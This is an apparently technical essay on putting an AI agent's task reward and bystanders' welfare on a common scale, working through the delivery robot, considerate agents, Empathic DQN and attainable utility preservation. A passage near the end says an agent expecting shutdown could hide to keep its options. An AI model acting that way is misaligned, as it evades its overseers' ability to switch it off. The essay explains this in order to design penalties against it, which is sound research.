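# Putting an AI agent's task reward and bystanders' welfare on a common scale

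## Why a weight on others' welfare has no fixed meaning

A caring weight is a number that multiplies bystanders' welfare in an artificial agent's objective. Bystanders are any people or other agents whose prospects the agent changes without working for them. The agent maximizes the sum of this weighted welfare and the reward for its own task. At a weight of zero it ignores bystanders' welfare, and as the weight rises it gives up more of its task for their sake. Researchers have proposed such objectives mainly to guard against side effects, meaning damage to things the agent's instructions never mentioned. But task reward and welfare are measured in different units, and neither has a natural unit. With the same weight of 0.1, a robot can therefore wake the neighbours or take a detour to spare them, depending on a choice of units that may have been an accident of programming.

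### The objective

Most of these agents come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical feedback. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The task reward is the series of these numbers for the agent's assigned job. For example, a delivery robot might lose one point for every step it takes, so short routes score better than long ones.

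A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. Its value function gives the total reward that a party can expect from each state onward while the agent follows the policy. Many systems discount the future by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. This keeps the total finite when a task never ends. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value.

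Bystanders can have value functions too. If a resident's prospects depend on the state in which a robot leaves the street, one can in principle write down what the resident may expect from each such state, and give the robot the objective

task reward + w × bystanders' welfare,

where w is the caring weight. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, trained agents on objectives of this form and called the multipliers "caring coefficients".

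*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates for reinforcement learning a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that gives a reason to combine parties' values by adding them. Suppose that each party's preferences over uncertain prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the combined preferences also obey them and are indifferent between two prospects whenever every party is. Then the combined value must equal a weighted sum of the individual values, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights, however, and their size depends on which of many equivalent numerical scales is used for each party's preferences.

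### The delivery example

In this hypothetical example, a robot must deliver a package to the far end of a street and loses one point of task reward per step. The direct route takes ten steps and passes under the window of a sleeping resident, who loses 20 points of welfare. Going around the block takes fourteen steps and doesn't disturb the resident, which counts as zero points of welfare. The robot could also go around the block and then carry up a parcel waiting for the resident by the front door, which takes sixty-four steps in total and gives the resident 5 points.

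At a weight w, the three options score −10 − 20w, −14 and −64 + 5w. The detour lowers the robot's reward by 4 points and spares the resident a loss of 20, so the robot goes around instead of waking the resident once w exceeds 4/20, or 0.2. Carrying up the parcel lowers the reward by another 50 points and raises the resident's welfare by 5, so the robot does that as well once w exceeds 10.

### One party alone

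Taken by themselves, the resident's figures imply both an order of preference and indifference between a quiet night for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the parcel and a 20% chance of a broken night, since 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. Multiplying all three figures by ten preserves both the order and the indifference, since 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 is still zero. Adding 7 to each figure also preserves both.

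John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that the numbers representing a party's preferences under risk are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. If one policy beats another by d points of expected total reward, multiplying by a positive number a changes the lead to a × d, which is still positive. Adding a constant changes both totals by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

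Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified which changes to the rewards of single steps do not change preferences over gambles between whole courses of events. The reward function can be multiplied by a positive constant, and rewards for transitions that can never occur can be changed freely. Potential shaping is also allowed if all starting states have the same potential. It adds to each step's reward the discounted "potential" of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Over a whole course of events, these additions cancel except for the potential at the start, so the total shifts by a constant. Anyone who needs only the optimal policy, and not the full set of preferences, can change the rewards in still more ways.

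The constant has to be added to the total, though, not to every step. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) explains that adding a large enough constant to each reward encourages an agent to prolong an episode, and subtracting such a constant makes it finish as fast as possible. Adding 2 points to each of the delivery robot's steps changes the three routes' scores from −10, −14 and −64 to +10, +14 and +64, so the longest route becomes the best, whereas adding 2 points to each total leaves the order unchanged. In a task that never ends, adding the constant to every step doesn't change the order of policies either, because every policy collects it at every step.

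### Two parties in one sum

If the robot maximizes the weighted sum and we multiply only the resident's figures by ten, those figures still represent the same preferences.

| Option | Task reward | Resident | Sum at weight 0.1 | Resident, times ten | Sum at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under the window | −10 | −20 | −12 | −200 | −30 |
| Go around the block | −14 | 0 | −14 | 0 | −14 |
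| Go around, carry up the parcel | −64 | +5 | −63.5 | +50 | −59 |

A weight of 0.1 sends the robot under the window with the original figures but around the block with the multiplied ones, because the switching points have moved from 0.2 and 10 to 0.02 and 1.

If we replace the resident's welfare B with aB + b, the objective becomes task reward + waB + wb. The last term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice. The factor a multiplies the weight, so the new figures at weight w lead to the same choice as the old figures at weight wa. A caring weight is therefore an exchange rate, in task points per resident point, and has no definite meaning unless both units are specified.

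A decision rule has rescaling invariance if multiplying one party's numbers by a positive constant never changes its choice. Maximizing a weighted sum does not have this property. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, raise this as a major objection to adding up several people's reward functions. A positive affine transformation of one person's rewards leaves that person's own best policy unchanged, but doubling those rewards may change the best policy for the sum. They add that one can infer a reward function that explains someone's behaviour, but cannot distinguish it from its positive affine transformations. A welfare function inferred from a resident's habits therefore has no fixed unit.

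### How scales drift apart

An engineer need not multiply anyone's numbers by ten to get this effect. Ordinary design decisions will do it.

The simplest cause is a difference in units. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) study agents that divide their belief among several ethical theories and add up the theories' scores. They observe that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets too much weight.

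The method used to estimate welfare can also determine its units. One popular method is to show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and assume that they make more mistakes when the two are close in value. In the version that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the probability of each answer depends on the difference in total reward multiplied by β, a parameter for the judge's reliability. If β is known, unlimited answers about fragments of behaviour determine the size of the possible rewards as well as their order. But halving all the rewards and doubling β leaves every probability the same. A designer who sets β to 1 for everybody will therefore assign smaller numbers to a resident who answers erratically than to a careful neighbour with the same stakes.

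Time horizon and discounting also affect the scale. *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions*, from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, shows that if no single reward exceeds R_max, no value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the resident's −20 is the discounted total of a lasting nuisance, worth −2 points every night, with a discount factor of 0.9. With a factor of 0.99, the same nuisance totals −200. This is the tenfold change in the table, caused by a parameter unrelated to how considerate the robot should be.

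When two parties discount at different rates, no fixed weight works. Pitis gives the example of an agent that values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 points, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 points, with a factor of 0.9. If the two discounted values are added, the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.20. Playing for two days before working is worth 3.18, working forever 3.00, and playing forever 1.00. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice and puts off work again, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans. This happens because, from today's perspective, the importance of work relative to play grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, with each day further into the future.

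The example illustrates a theorem. Pitis proves that preferences combined by a weighted sum can obey the expected-utility axioms, respect unanimous indifference and stay consistent over time only if the parties share one discount factor. A parcel company that thinks in hours and a resident who will live on that street for years have little reason to discount the future at the same rate. Pitis instead lets the combined reward depend on what has already happened, which adds one parameter per objective.

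The number of bystanders matters in a similar way. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari and colleagues) gives one objective that averages over a set of possible value functions, which may belong to different agents, and another that sums over agents, each with its own coefficient. Suppose fifty residents live on the street and each loses 20 points if the robot wakes them. The average loss is 20 and the total loss is 1,000, so the robot takes the detour at weights above 0.2 under the averaging rule and above 0.004 under the summing rule. If only one of the fifty sleeps by an open window, the average loss falls to 0.4 points, and under the averaging rule the robot wakes that resident at any weight below 10. The choice between the rules involves more than units. Whether fifty broken nights should count fifty times as much as one is a moral question, and a programmer who picks the sum or the average has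 answered it, perhaps without meaning to.

Finally, a weight's meaning depends on when the two terms enter the objective. In *Be Considerate*, the agent collects task reward at every step, but the bystanders' term is added only once, on the step that ends the episode, so only the task side grows with the number of steps. Suppose an engineer gives the delivery robot finer control by splitting each step into ten, and keeps the penalty of one point per step. The penalties for the routes become 100, 140 and 640 points, the resident's figures don't change, and the switching points rise from 0.2 and 10 to 2 and 100.

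Discounting complicates this arrangement further. Under the original step count and a discount factor of 0.99, a term that arrives at the end of the ten-step route keeps about 90% of its size, and one at the end of the sixty-four-step route keeps about 53%. A constant added to the resident's figures therefore counts for more on the shorter route and no longer cancels. This means the zero point also affects the comparison between routes, although it makes no difference in a one-off choice.

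### Scale and degree of care

A caring weight combines a measurement question with a moral one. Writing the weight as w = c × k separates the two. The factor k converts the resident's points into task points, so that equal gains get equal numbers whoever receives them. The factor c is the degree of care. At c = 1 the agent counts a gain to the resident as much as an equal gain on the task side, at c = 0.5 it counts the resident's gain half as much, and at c = 0 it ignores that gain.

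In the delivery example, a weight of 0.1 may come from k = 1 and c = 0.1, in which case the robot gives the resident a tenth of the consideration it gives its own job. But the weight may equally come from k = 0.1 and c = 1. That robot is impartial, and its weight is low only because one unit on the resident's scale equals a tenth of a task point. The broken night then amounts to 2 task points and the detour loses 4, so the impartial robot also takes the direct route under the window. Because both robots behave the same way, we need to know k to judge whether a robot with this weight is callous.

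Ecoffet and Lehman keep the corresponding factors separate for ethical theories. Each theory has a credence, which is the degree of belief that the agent or its designer places in it, and a function that scores actions. Credences are probabilities that add up to one, and a designer could take them from a survey of the people concerned. Such a survey would not put the theories' scores on one scale, and Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarian and rule-based theories have a common scale at all. Caring weights closely resemble credences, but unlike a credence of 0.3, which already has a meaning as a probability, a degree of care has no meaning until the scale is settled, because "half as much as an equal gain" presupposes a way to recognize equal gains.

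A designer can instead try several weights in a simulator and keep the one that produces sensible behaviour, which may be good enough for a single fixed system. But this procedure settles only the product c × k, for the scales in use at the time. If the next version of the system estimates residents' welfare from new data, or plans over a longer horizon, k changes, and the designer has no way to calculate how much the tuned weight should change to compensate. The lack of a fixed scale would also undermine any attempt to regulate the degree of care. If a rule required delivery robots to give bystanders a weight of at least 0.5, a manufacturer could comply by dividing all the bystanders' welfare numbers by a hundred and raising the weight to 0.5, and the robots might then behave worse than before.

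Finding k is an instance of an old problem in economics and moral philosophy, the interpersonal comparison of utility, which means judging whether one party gains or loses more than another. The relevant kind here is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls a unit comparison, the ratio between one person's gain from a change and another person's gain from a change. That ratio has no meaning if each person's welfare function can be scaled and shifted separately without losing information. A utilitarian sum requires that all the functions be scaled by the same factor, though each may still be shifted separately. Standard payoff models in game theory do not meet this condition by default, as *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) points out. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparisons between persons have no meaning at all,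 a view that remains in dispute. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts the problem among the open questions for machines whose actions affect more than one person. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of aggregating expected utilities all amount to adding up utilities in a common unit, and that they differ only in which unit is implicitly used.

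## Two agents built with a weight on others

Two reinforcement learning agents show how a caring weight behaves in practice. For the considerate agent of Alamdari and colleagues, the designer supplies the bystanders' value functions and has to correct any mismatch of scale through the weight. Empathic DQN, introduced in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), values a bystander's situation by the agent's own rewards, which assumes that both parties share one scale.

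### How the considerate agent works

Alamdari and colleagues imagine a kitchen that students share. One agent cooks a meal and leaves, and then the others come in to cook theirs. Only the first agent learns, while the others follow fixed policies. The first agent cannot direct or reward them, but its choices determine the state of the kitchen when they arrive.

The designer gives the agent a finite set of value functions that the others might have, with a probability P(V) for each function V. Each function can belong to a different person, or they can all be guesses about the same person. On every step before the last, the agent receives α₁r, where r is its task reward. On the step that brings it to a final state s′, it receives

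α₁r + γα₂F(s′),

where γ is the discount factor and F(s′) summarizes what the final state is worth to the others. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are the two caring coefficients. Multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so only their ratio matters. In the experiments α₁ and γ are both 1, which makes α₂ the caring weight w of the previous section.

Because the term for others is added only at the end, an agent that expects it to be negative can avoid it by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, when F is the expected value, the best policy does finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and at least one policy can complete the task. Under those conditions, never finishing leads to an infinite loss.

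### Three summaries of the others' values

The function F can take three forms:

- The expected value is the sum of P(V) × V(s′) over all the value functions.
- The worst case is the lowest V(s′) among the functions with a positive probability.
- The losses-only form is the sum of P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the agent started. Making someone worse off lowers this sum, but making them better off doesn't raise it.

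In one experiment, where an agent leaves a doll depends on how it accounts for the welfare of others. Six agents enter a room one after another, each through its own entrance, to play with the doll, and each loses 1 point per step. The first agent decides where to leave the doll. If it uses the expected value and a weight of 10, it puts the doll near the majority of the agents. If it uses the worst case, it minimizes the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would harm the sixth agent. An earlier workshop paper by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, reports the same placements with a weight of 5, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two weights.

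If the starting state in the delivery example is a quiet night, worth zero to the resident, the expected value gives the same switching points as before, 0.2 and 10. If only losses count, the parcel is worth zero instead of 5, so the robot never carries it up. The switch at 0.2 remains, and it still depends on the resident's units. Alamdari and colleagues also point out, in a 2021 preprint of the study, that the losses-only form allows an agent to do harm and then just enough good to cancel it.

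To use the worst case, a designer has to know who is worse off, as well as who gains more from a change. Without discounting, adding a constant to one party's values doesn't affect the robot's choice under the expected value, or under losses only, where V(s′) and V(s₀) rise together. But it can change which party has the lowest value. Suppose a second resident lives around the block and loses 6 points if the robot comes that way. The lowest value is then −20 on the direct route and −6 on the detour, so the robot takes the detour if the weight is high enough. Now add 30 to the first resident's values, which leaves that resident's preferences unchanged. Those values become 10 on the direct route and 30 on the detour, while the second resident's are still 0 and −6. The second resident now has the lowest value on both routes, and the robot passes under the first resident's window at any weight.

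### The kitchen tests

In the main comparison, Alamdari and colleagues used the expected value with a weight of 1. They compared the considerate agent with one that had only the task reward and one that used a method based on work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. That method values the final state by what the acting agent itself could do there later. Attainable utility preservation, another method for limiting side effects, is also based on the agent's own abilities. Each cell of the table gives the extra steps for the acting agent and then for the next one, compared with what each would need starting from the original kitchen and ignoring everyone else.

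| Method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Own future abilities | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate agent | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, an agent that leaves the fridge open ruins the next agent's ingredients, and closing the fridge takes one step. In the peanut test, the next agent has an allergy. Cleaning the kitchen takes one step and disinfecting it takes two, but under the method based on the agent's own abilities, the acting agent only cleans because it has no allergy itself. In the salt test, the same method leads a tall agent to put the salt on a top shelf, and the shorter agent who comes next loses a step. In the cookie test, the acting agent uses one step to turn on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps.

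These results show that it matters whose abilities the value functions describe, but they show much less about the weight. An agent that can never finish its meal loses 1 point per step forever, so in principle any positive weight justifies closing the fridge or disinfecting the kitchen. Any positive weight is also enough to justify using the lower shelf, which takes no more steps than the top one. Only the cookie test depends on the size of the weight. Turning on the oven takes the agent one step and saves the other agent two, so the agent should do it at weights above 0.5.

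Even that threshold is meaningful only because the experimenters gave every cook a loss of 1 per step. If the next cook lost 0.1 per step instead, it would behave exactly as before, but the two saved steps would be worth 0.2 points, and an agent with a weight of 1 would leave the oven off.

### When more caring lowers the average

Alamdari and colleagues used the same common unit in Craft-World, a grid inspired by the game Minecraft. Two agents enter in turn, and each must make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. The researchers raised the weight the first agent gives to the second from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At zero, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make its box. At small positive weights, the first agent returns the key on its way out, which lowers its own reward slightly and helps the second agent greatly. At higher weights, it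 also carries extra materials to the factory. In the 2021 preprint, leaving extra wood there lowers its reward by 12 points. The second agent gains less than that, so the average reward of the two falls.

The average reward declines at weights above 1 because the agent becomes willing to give up more than one of its own points to provide one for the second agent. At a weight of 1 it maximizes the plain sum of the two rewards, so no other weight can give a higher average. But the sum depends on the units. If we multiply the second agent's rewards by ten, the highest average comes from the behaviour that used to require a weight of 10, which is at least as self-sacrificing as anything in the experiment. The finding that an agent can care too much therefore applies to agents whose points already have equal worth.

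The preprint also includes a version in which both agents work at the same time, and the caring agent receives the other's reward, multiplied by the weight, at every step. Alamdari and colleagues calculated where its behaviour changes:

| Weight | What the caring agent does | Its reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key before leaving | −25 | −33 |
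| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The caring agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the other agent gains 90, so the caring agent starts returning it at a weight of 1/90. Letting the other agent go first loses the caring agent 8 points and gains the other 8, so it starts doing that at a weight of 1. Most of the 90 points come from avoiding a 100-point penalty that the second agent receives if it can't complete its task. If the penalty were 1,000, the second agent would gain 990 points from getting the key back, and the caring agent would start returning it at a weight of about 0.001. The weight at which it lets the other go first would still be 1, because the second agent finishes its task either way.

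### The garden test

In another test, three agents walk to the same exit one after another, losing 1 point per step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone tramples it. Only agent 1 learns. It gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1 each, and the experimenters vary its coefficient for agent 2.

With a weight of 0 on others, agent 1 walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces agent 3 to take the longer path. If the fence prevents one trampling, its benefit is 20 points times the weight, which must outweigh the 50 points plus the extra steps it imposes on others. Building the fence therefore becomes worthwhile at a weight somewhat above 2.5.

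Here the experimenters had to decide how many steps a trampled garden is worth, and they chose 20. If the loss were 2 points instead, the fence would be worth 20 points at the same weight of 10, and the agent wouldn't build it. As with the callous and impartial delivery robots, you can't tell from behaviour alone how much the agent cares.

### Counting who can act

A variant of the considerate agent avoids this ambiguity on the bystanders' side. The agent counts who can still carry out some activity, rather than estimating how much each person gains. In reinforcement learning, an option is a reusable piece of behaviour, such as fetching a package, and its initiation set is the set of states from which someone can begin it. In this variant, F(s′) is the probability that the next person can begin their option from the state the agent leaves behind.

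In the test, five people may later want a package from a locked mail room. The agent fetches its own package, losing 1 point per step, and then must leave the key in one of three places. Two people can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area. Each person is equally likely to come next, so the places score 0.4, 0.8 and 1. The agent leaves the key in Room 1 when its weight on others is 1, in Room 2 when the weight is 5, and in the distant common area when it is 25.

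Multiplying the weight by the change in probability gives the number of extra steps the agent will take:

| Improvement in access | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 40% to 80% | 0.4 steps | 2 steps | 10 steps |
| From 80% to 100% | 0.2 steps | 1 step | 5 steps |

The agent's choices therefore place Room 2 between 0.4 and 2 steps further away than Room 1, and the common area between 1 and 5 steps further than Room 2.

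Alamdari and colleagues describe the weight in this variant as a "budget", the negative reward that the agent will accept to let the option go ahead. With a weight of 5, the agent will take at most five steps to go from nobody having access to everybody having it, or one step for each of the five people. The weight is easy to interpret because a probability always runs from 0 to 1, and multiplying someone's utility by ten doesn't change whether that person can open a door. In the delivery example, we could count whether the resident can sleep. The three options then score −10, −14 + w and −64 + w, and the robot takes the detour when w exceeds 4. A manager or a neighbour can understand the rule that the robot will walk up to w extra steps to let someone sleep.

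This unit is easy to read, but it ignores how much access matters to each person. Access to a package of urgent medicine counts as much as access to a catalogue, and the resident's parcel doesn't count at all because it doesn't affect sleep. Alamdari and colleagues offer another variant that multiplies each person's access by its value to them, but this brings back the original problem of scale. The budget also depends on how many people share it. With ten equally likely users instead of five, a weight of 5 allows only half a step per person. The task reward still needs a fixed unit, which here is the length of a step.

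### What the designers leave open

Alamdari and colleagues list as a limitation that different agents may gain rewards at very different scales, which they call a classic philosophical problem. They write that one could try to correct for this through the caring coefficients, but that the right values may be difficult to determine. They also leave open how to obtain a realistic set of value functions. In the preprint, they suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but nothing guarantees that these methods would produce numbers in the same unit.

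Using the coefficients for this correction would merge the two factors in w = c × k, the degree of care (c) and the conversion between units (k). The garden test already gives each bystander a separate coefficient. If a designer sets one person's coefficient at 3 and another's at 1, the difference may correct for the first person's smaller numbers, or it may be favouritism. An auditor would need the conversion factors to tell which.

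Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) present the same formula in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* as a way to make AI systems respect people with different values. They keep the two coefficients, retell the garden test with neighbours called Alice and Bob, and do not return to the question of reward scales. They suggest giving larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns, which assumes that the returns are comparable. They also suggest combining the values within a group by voting, as in *Policy Aggregation*, which would avoid adding up those people's rewards.

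### How Empathic DQN works

Bussmann and colleagues took loose inspiration from the golden rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. Their agent uses Q-functions, which give the total reward that a party can expect after taking a certain action in a certain state. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns to estimate such a function. Empathic DQN trains two of them. The network Q estimates the agent's own prospects, and Q_emp combines them with those of one other party. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

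1. It takes the action with the highest Q_emp, apart from occasional random actions for exploration.
2. It records the reward r and the next state s′, and constructs a second state s″, in which the agent and the other party have exchanged places.
3. It trains Q towards the target y = r + γ max Q(s′, a), where the maximum is over the possible next actions a.
4. It trains Q_emp towards the target βy + (1 − β)γ max Q(s″, a).

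β is the selfishness parameter. An agent with β = 1 is an ordinary DQN, and one with β = 0 considers only the other party. Dividing both terms by β gives a caring weight of (1 − β)/β, which is 1 when β = 0.5 and 3 when β = 0.25.

Both terms come from the same function, Q. If a programmer multiplies the task reward by ten, the agent's prospects and its estimate of the other's prospects both grow tenfold, and the choice stays the same. The calculation doesn't use the other party's own numbers, so rescaling them would have no effect. The two parties also share a discount factor and a time horizon. In terms of w = c × k, the algorithm sets k to 1, so the selfishness parameter directly expresses how much the agent cares about the other. This all assumes that being in the other's place is worth the same to the other as it would be to the agent.

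### A cat and nine batteries

In the first test, a robot and a cat share a grid. The cat moves at random. When they collide, the one that had been above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns 1 point for every step it stays in operation, up to 500 steps, and the episode ends early if the cat harms it. A harmed cat leaves the grid.

Over five runs of each method, robots with lower selfishness harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, because a robot that gets rid of the cat removes the only danger to itself. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. Bussmann and colleagues also trained an ordinary DQN with a penalty of 100 points for each harmed cat, which reduced harm as well. That penalty is an exchange rate set by hand, which equates harming one cat with losing 100 steps of operation. Empathic DQN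 doesn't require the designer to choose this number, because the robot learns from experience how much it loses in a collision and applies the same figure to the cat.

The second test has a robot, a randomly moving human and nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery they collect is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4 points. If it takes five and leaves four for the human, it gets 4 and the human gets 3.4, for a total of 7.4. An empathic robot can recognize that sharing gives a higher total, because in the human's place its first battery would be worth more to it than its fifth is now.

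Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total divided by the sum of both. Robots with a selfishness of 0.5 had the highest equality scores. Selfish robots took too many batteries, and robots with a selfishness of 0.25 ended up with fewer than the human. When the robot gets five batteries and the human four, their totals are 4 and 3.4 points, and the score is 6.8/7.4, or about 0.92. If batteries mattered ten times as much to the human, the same four would be worth 34 points and the score would fall to 8/38, or about 0.21, even though the split is as even as nine batteries allow. In both tests, the experimenters chose worlds in which the robot's assumption was largely true.

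### When the bystander has other needs

The assumption fails in the delivery example. If the robot imagines itself in the resident's bed, it still has to reach the far end of the street, and noise doesn't lower its reward. The imagined state is therefore equally good whichever route the robot takes, so the resident's term cancels out and the robot passes under the window at every selfishness above zero. Lowering the parameter from 0.5 to 0.01 would not help, because the robot would still lack the information that noise bothers the resident.

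In a similar example from Bussmann and colleagues, a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat wouldn't. People also disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. The researchers suggest applying the method mainly to kinds of reward that many agents share, such as physical harm, and letting others signal when the agent has misjudged them. They also mention a "platinum rule" of treating others as *they* would want, which would require learning other people's preferences. This rule is closer to the exchange of places that Harsanyi imagined, in which one takes on the other person's tastes along with their circumstances.

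Even when a robot and a person share a need, it may not matter equally to both. A robot that a technician can repair in an hour may lose little from a fall, and it would then assign the same small loss to a person's fall. This error is harder to notice than the one about the wall socket, because the robot does avoid pushing people over when that doesn't interfere with its task. The peanut test in the kitchen shows a related failure, in which an agent that judged the kitchen by its own abilities cleaned up for the next cook, but not thoroughly enough for someone with an allergy.

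The experiments also made swapping places easier than it would be in practice. Bussmann and colleagues hand-coded the swap, and the robot could construct the cat's situation even when it couldn't see the cat. Their algorithm considers one other party at a time. For several parties, they propose averaging the estimates, or taking the lowest one to focus on suffering.

### Later agents

Later researchers tried to learn the bystander's own preferences and then put them on the agent's scale. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, infer another agent's rewards from its behaviour. Behaviour doesn't determine the size of those rewards, so the researchers multiply the inferred rewards by a constant that makes the absolute values of the other agent's reward weights add up to the same total as the learning agent's. If the inferred rewards were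 ten times larger, the constant would be ten times smaller, and the scaled rewards would be the same.

But the total depends on which events the designer lists and how large the learner's own rewards are. In one version of Pac-Man, the learner plays as Pac-Man and gets 10 points for a pellet, 100 for winning, 50 for harming the ghost, −500 for being killed and −1 for each step. The absolute values add up to 661, so the ghost's values must add up to 661 too. In the smallest maze, the method assigned the ghost an average of −290 for being harmed and −257 for each step. A step therefore counts 257 times as much for the ghost as for Pac-Man. If the designer raised Pac-Man's penalty for dying to 5,000, all the ghost's values would grow almost eightfold, even though the ghost hadn't changed.

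The sympathetic agent also has no fixed caring weight. It becomes more selfish when the next state looks much better for the other agent than for itself, and less selfish in the opposite case. In the smallest maze, selfishness averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pac-Man killed, which correspond to caring weights of about 2.7 and 0.16. The selfishness formula compares the two agents' estimated values without the scaling constant, so a difference in units can still affect the result. The sympathetic Pac-Man nevertheless won more often than a selfish one and harmed the ghost less. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that always avoiding the ghost is an easier policy to learn.

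*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) returns to using the learning agent's own scale, but doesn't assume that the other agent has the same preferences. A neural network changes the other agent's situation into one in which the learner would act the same way, and the learner's Q-function then estimates the value of this imagined situation. If the other agent walks towards a green pellet and the learner likes red ones, the network turns the green pellet red, and the learner's value for a red pellet is used as the estimate of the green pellet's value to the other agent.

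In a game where two agents could harm each other, the earlier sympathetic agent harmed the other in 45% of episodes, and the two versions of the new one did so in 24% and 17%. The margins of error were 10 to 15 percentage points, so the smaller improvement is uncertain. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the earlier agent's poor result to its scaling method. Their own method assumes that whatever one agent values has a counterpart that the other values to a similar degree. A robot that values short routes can therefore recognize that a resident values quiet, but it cannot discover that the resident values quiet ten times as much as the robot values short routes. Senadeera and colleagues add that their method works poorly when the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or unlike any of them.

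Other work changes the baseline but not the scale. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines several value functions and receives a penalty for the average loss its action causes across them. The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Comparing with the starting state instead would penalize the delivery robot if a thunderstorm woke the resident. However, a value function with larger numbers still counts for more in the average.

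*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests such a penalty on teams of language-model agents, which ask one another for favours that may damage an absent team's work. Among favours designed as traps, penalising this damage reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success rate fell by the same amount. The paper also tests an alternative, telling the agents which of their earlier changes had caused errors for others. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways, without anyone having to decide how much weight to give the damage.

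## Dividing a penalty by the impact of a reference action

One way to measure a disturbance is by how many times worse it is than a small, familiar one, such as a single ring of a doorbell. Attainable utility preservation, a method Alexander Turner proposed in 2018 for limiting an agent's side effects, measures its penalty this way. Turner wanted to restrain agents with badly specified goals, not to weigh anyone's welfare, but his penalty, like a caring weight, had arbitrary units. He therefore divided it by the impact of a reference action, a small, standard action that serves as the unit. This division solves part of the problem for bystanders.

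### The penalty

Suppose a factory robot breaks an expensive machine because its task reward doesn't mention the machine. The designers can correct the reward afterwards, but the machine stays broken. A working machine would have been useful for many other goals, probably including the one the designers really had in mind. The method therefore gives the agent extra reward functions, called auxiliary rewards, and subtracts points when the agent changes how well it could pursue them. Turner explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the agent starts from a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and that the auxiliary rewards in the first experiments were random.

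The attainable utility of a goal is the total reward the agent could expect if it dropped its task and pursued that goal as well as possible. It is like the money someone could earn over the next year, rather than the money they have now. The agent calculates the penalty for each possible action by comparing each goal's attainable utility after that action with its attainable utility after doing nothing, then adding up the absolute differences.

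The penalty uses absolute values, so the agent loses points for becoming more able as well as for becoming less able. It penalizes gains because people may want to switch the agent off. An agent that expects this could hide, which would raise its attainable utilities above what they would be if it did nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the method protects the agent's own options. To protect bystanders directly, a designer would therefore have to replace the auxiliary rewards with the bystanders' value functions.

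### One paperclip

In the 2018 version, every goal has a utility between 0 and 1, and the utility is 0 if someone has switched the agent off. The agent evaluates a plan as follows:

1. For each action in the plan, it finds the absolute change in every attainable utility, compared with doing nothing from that point on.
2. It multiplies each change by a weight, which is larger for goals that a shorter computer program can describe, and adds up the results. The weights are small enough to keep this penalty between 0 and 1.
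3. It calculates the same kind of penalty for the reference action, which sends a signal to a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The result is the impact unit.
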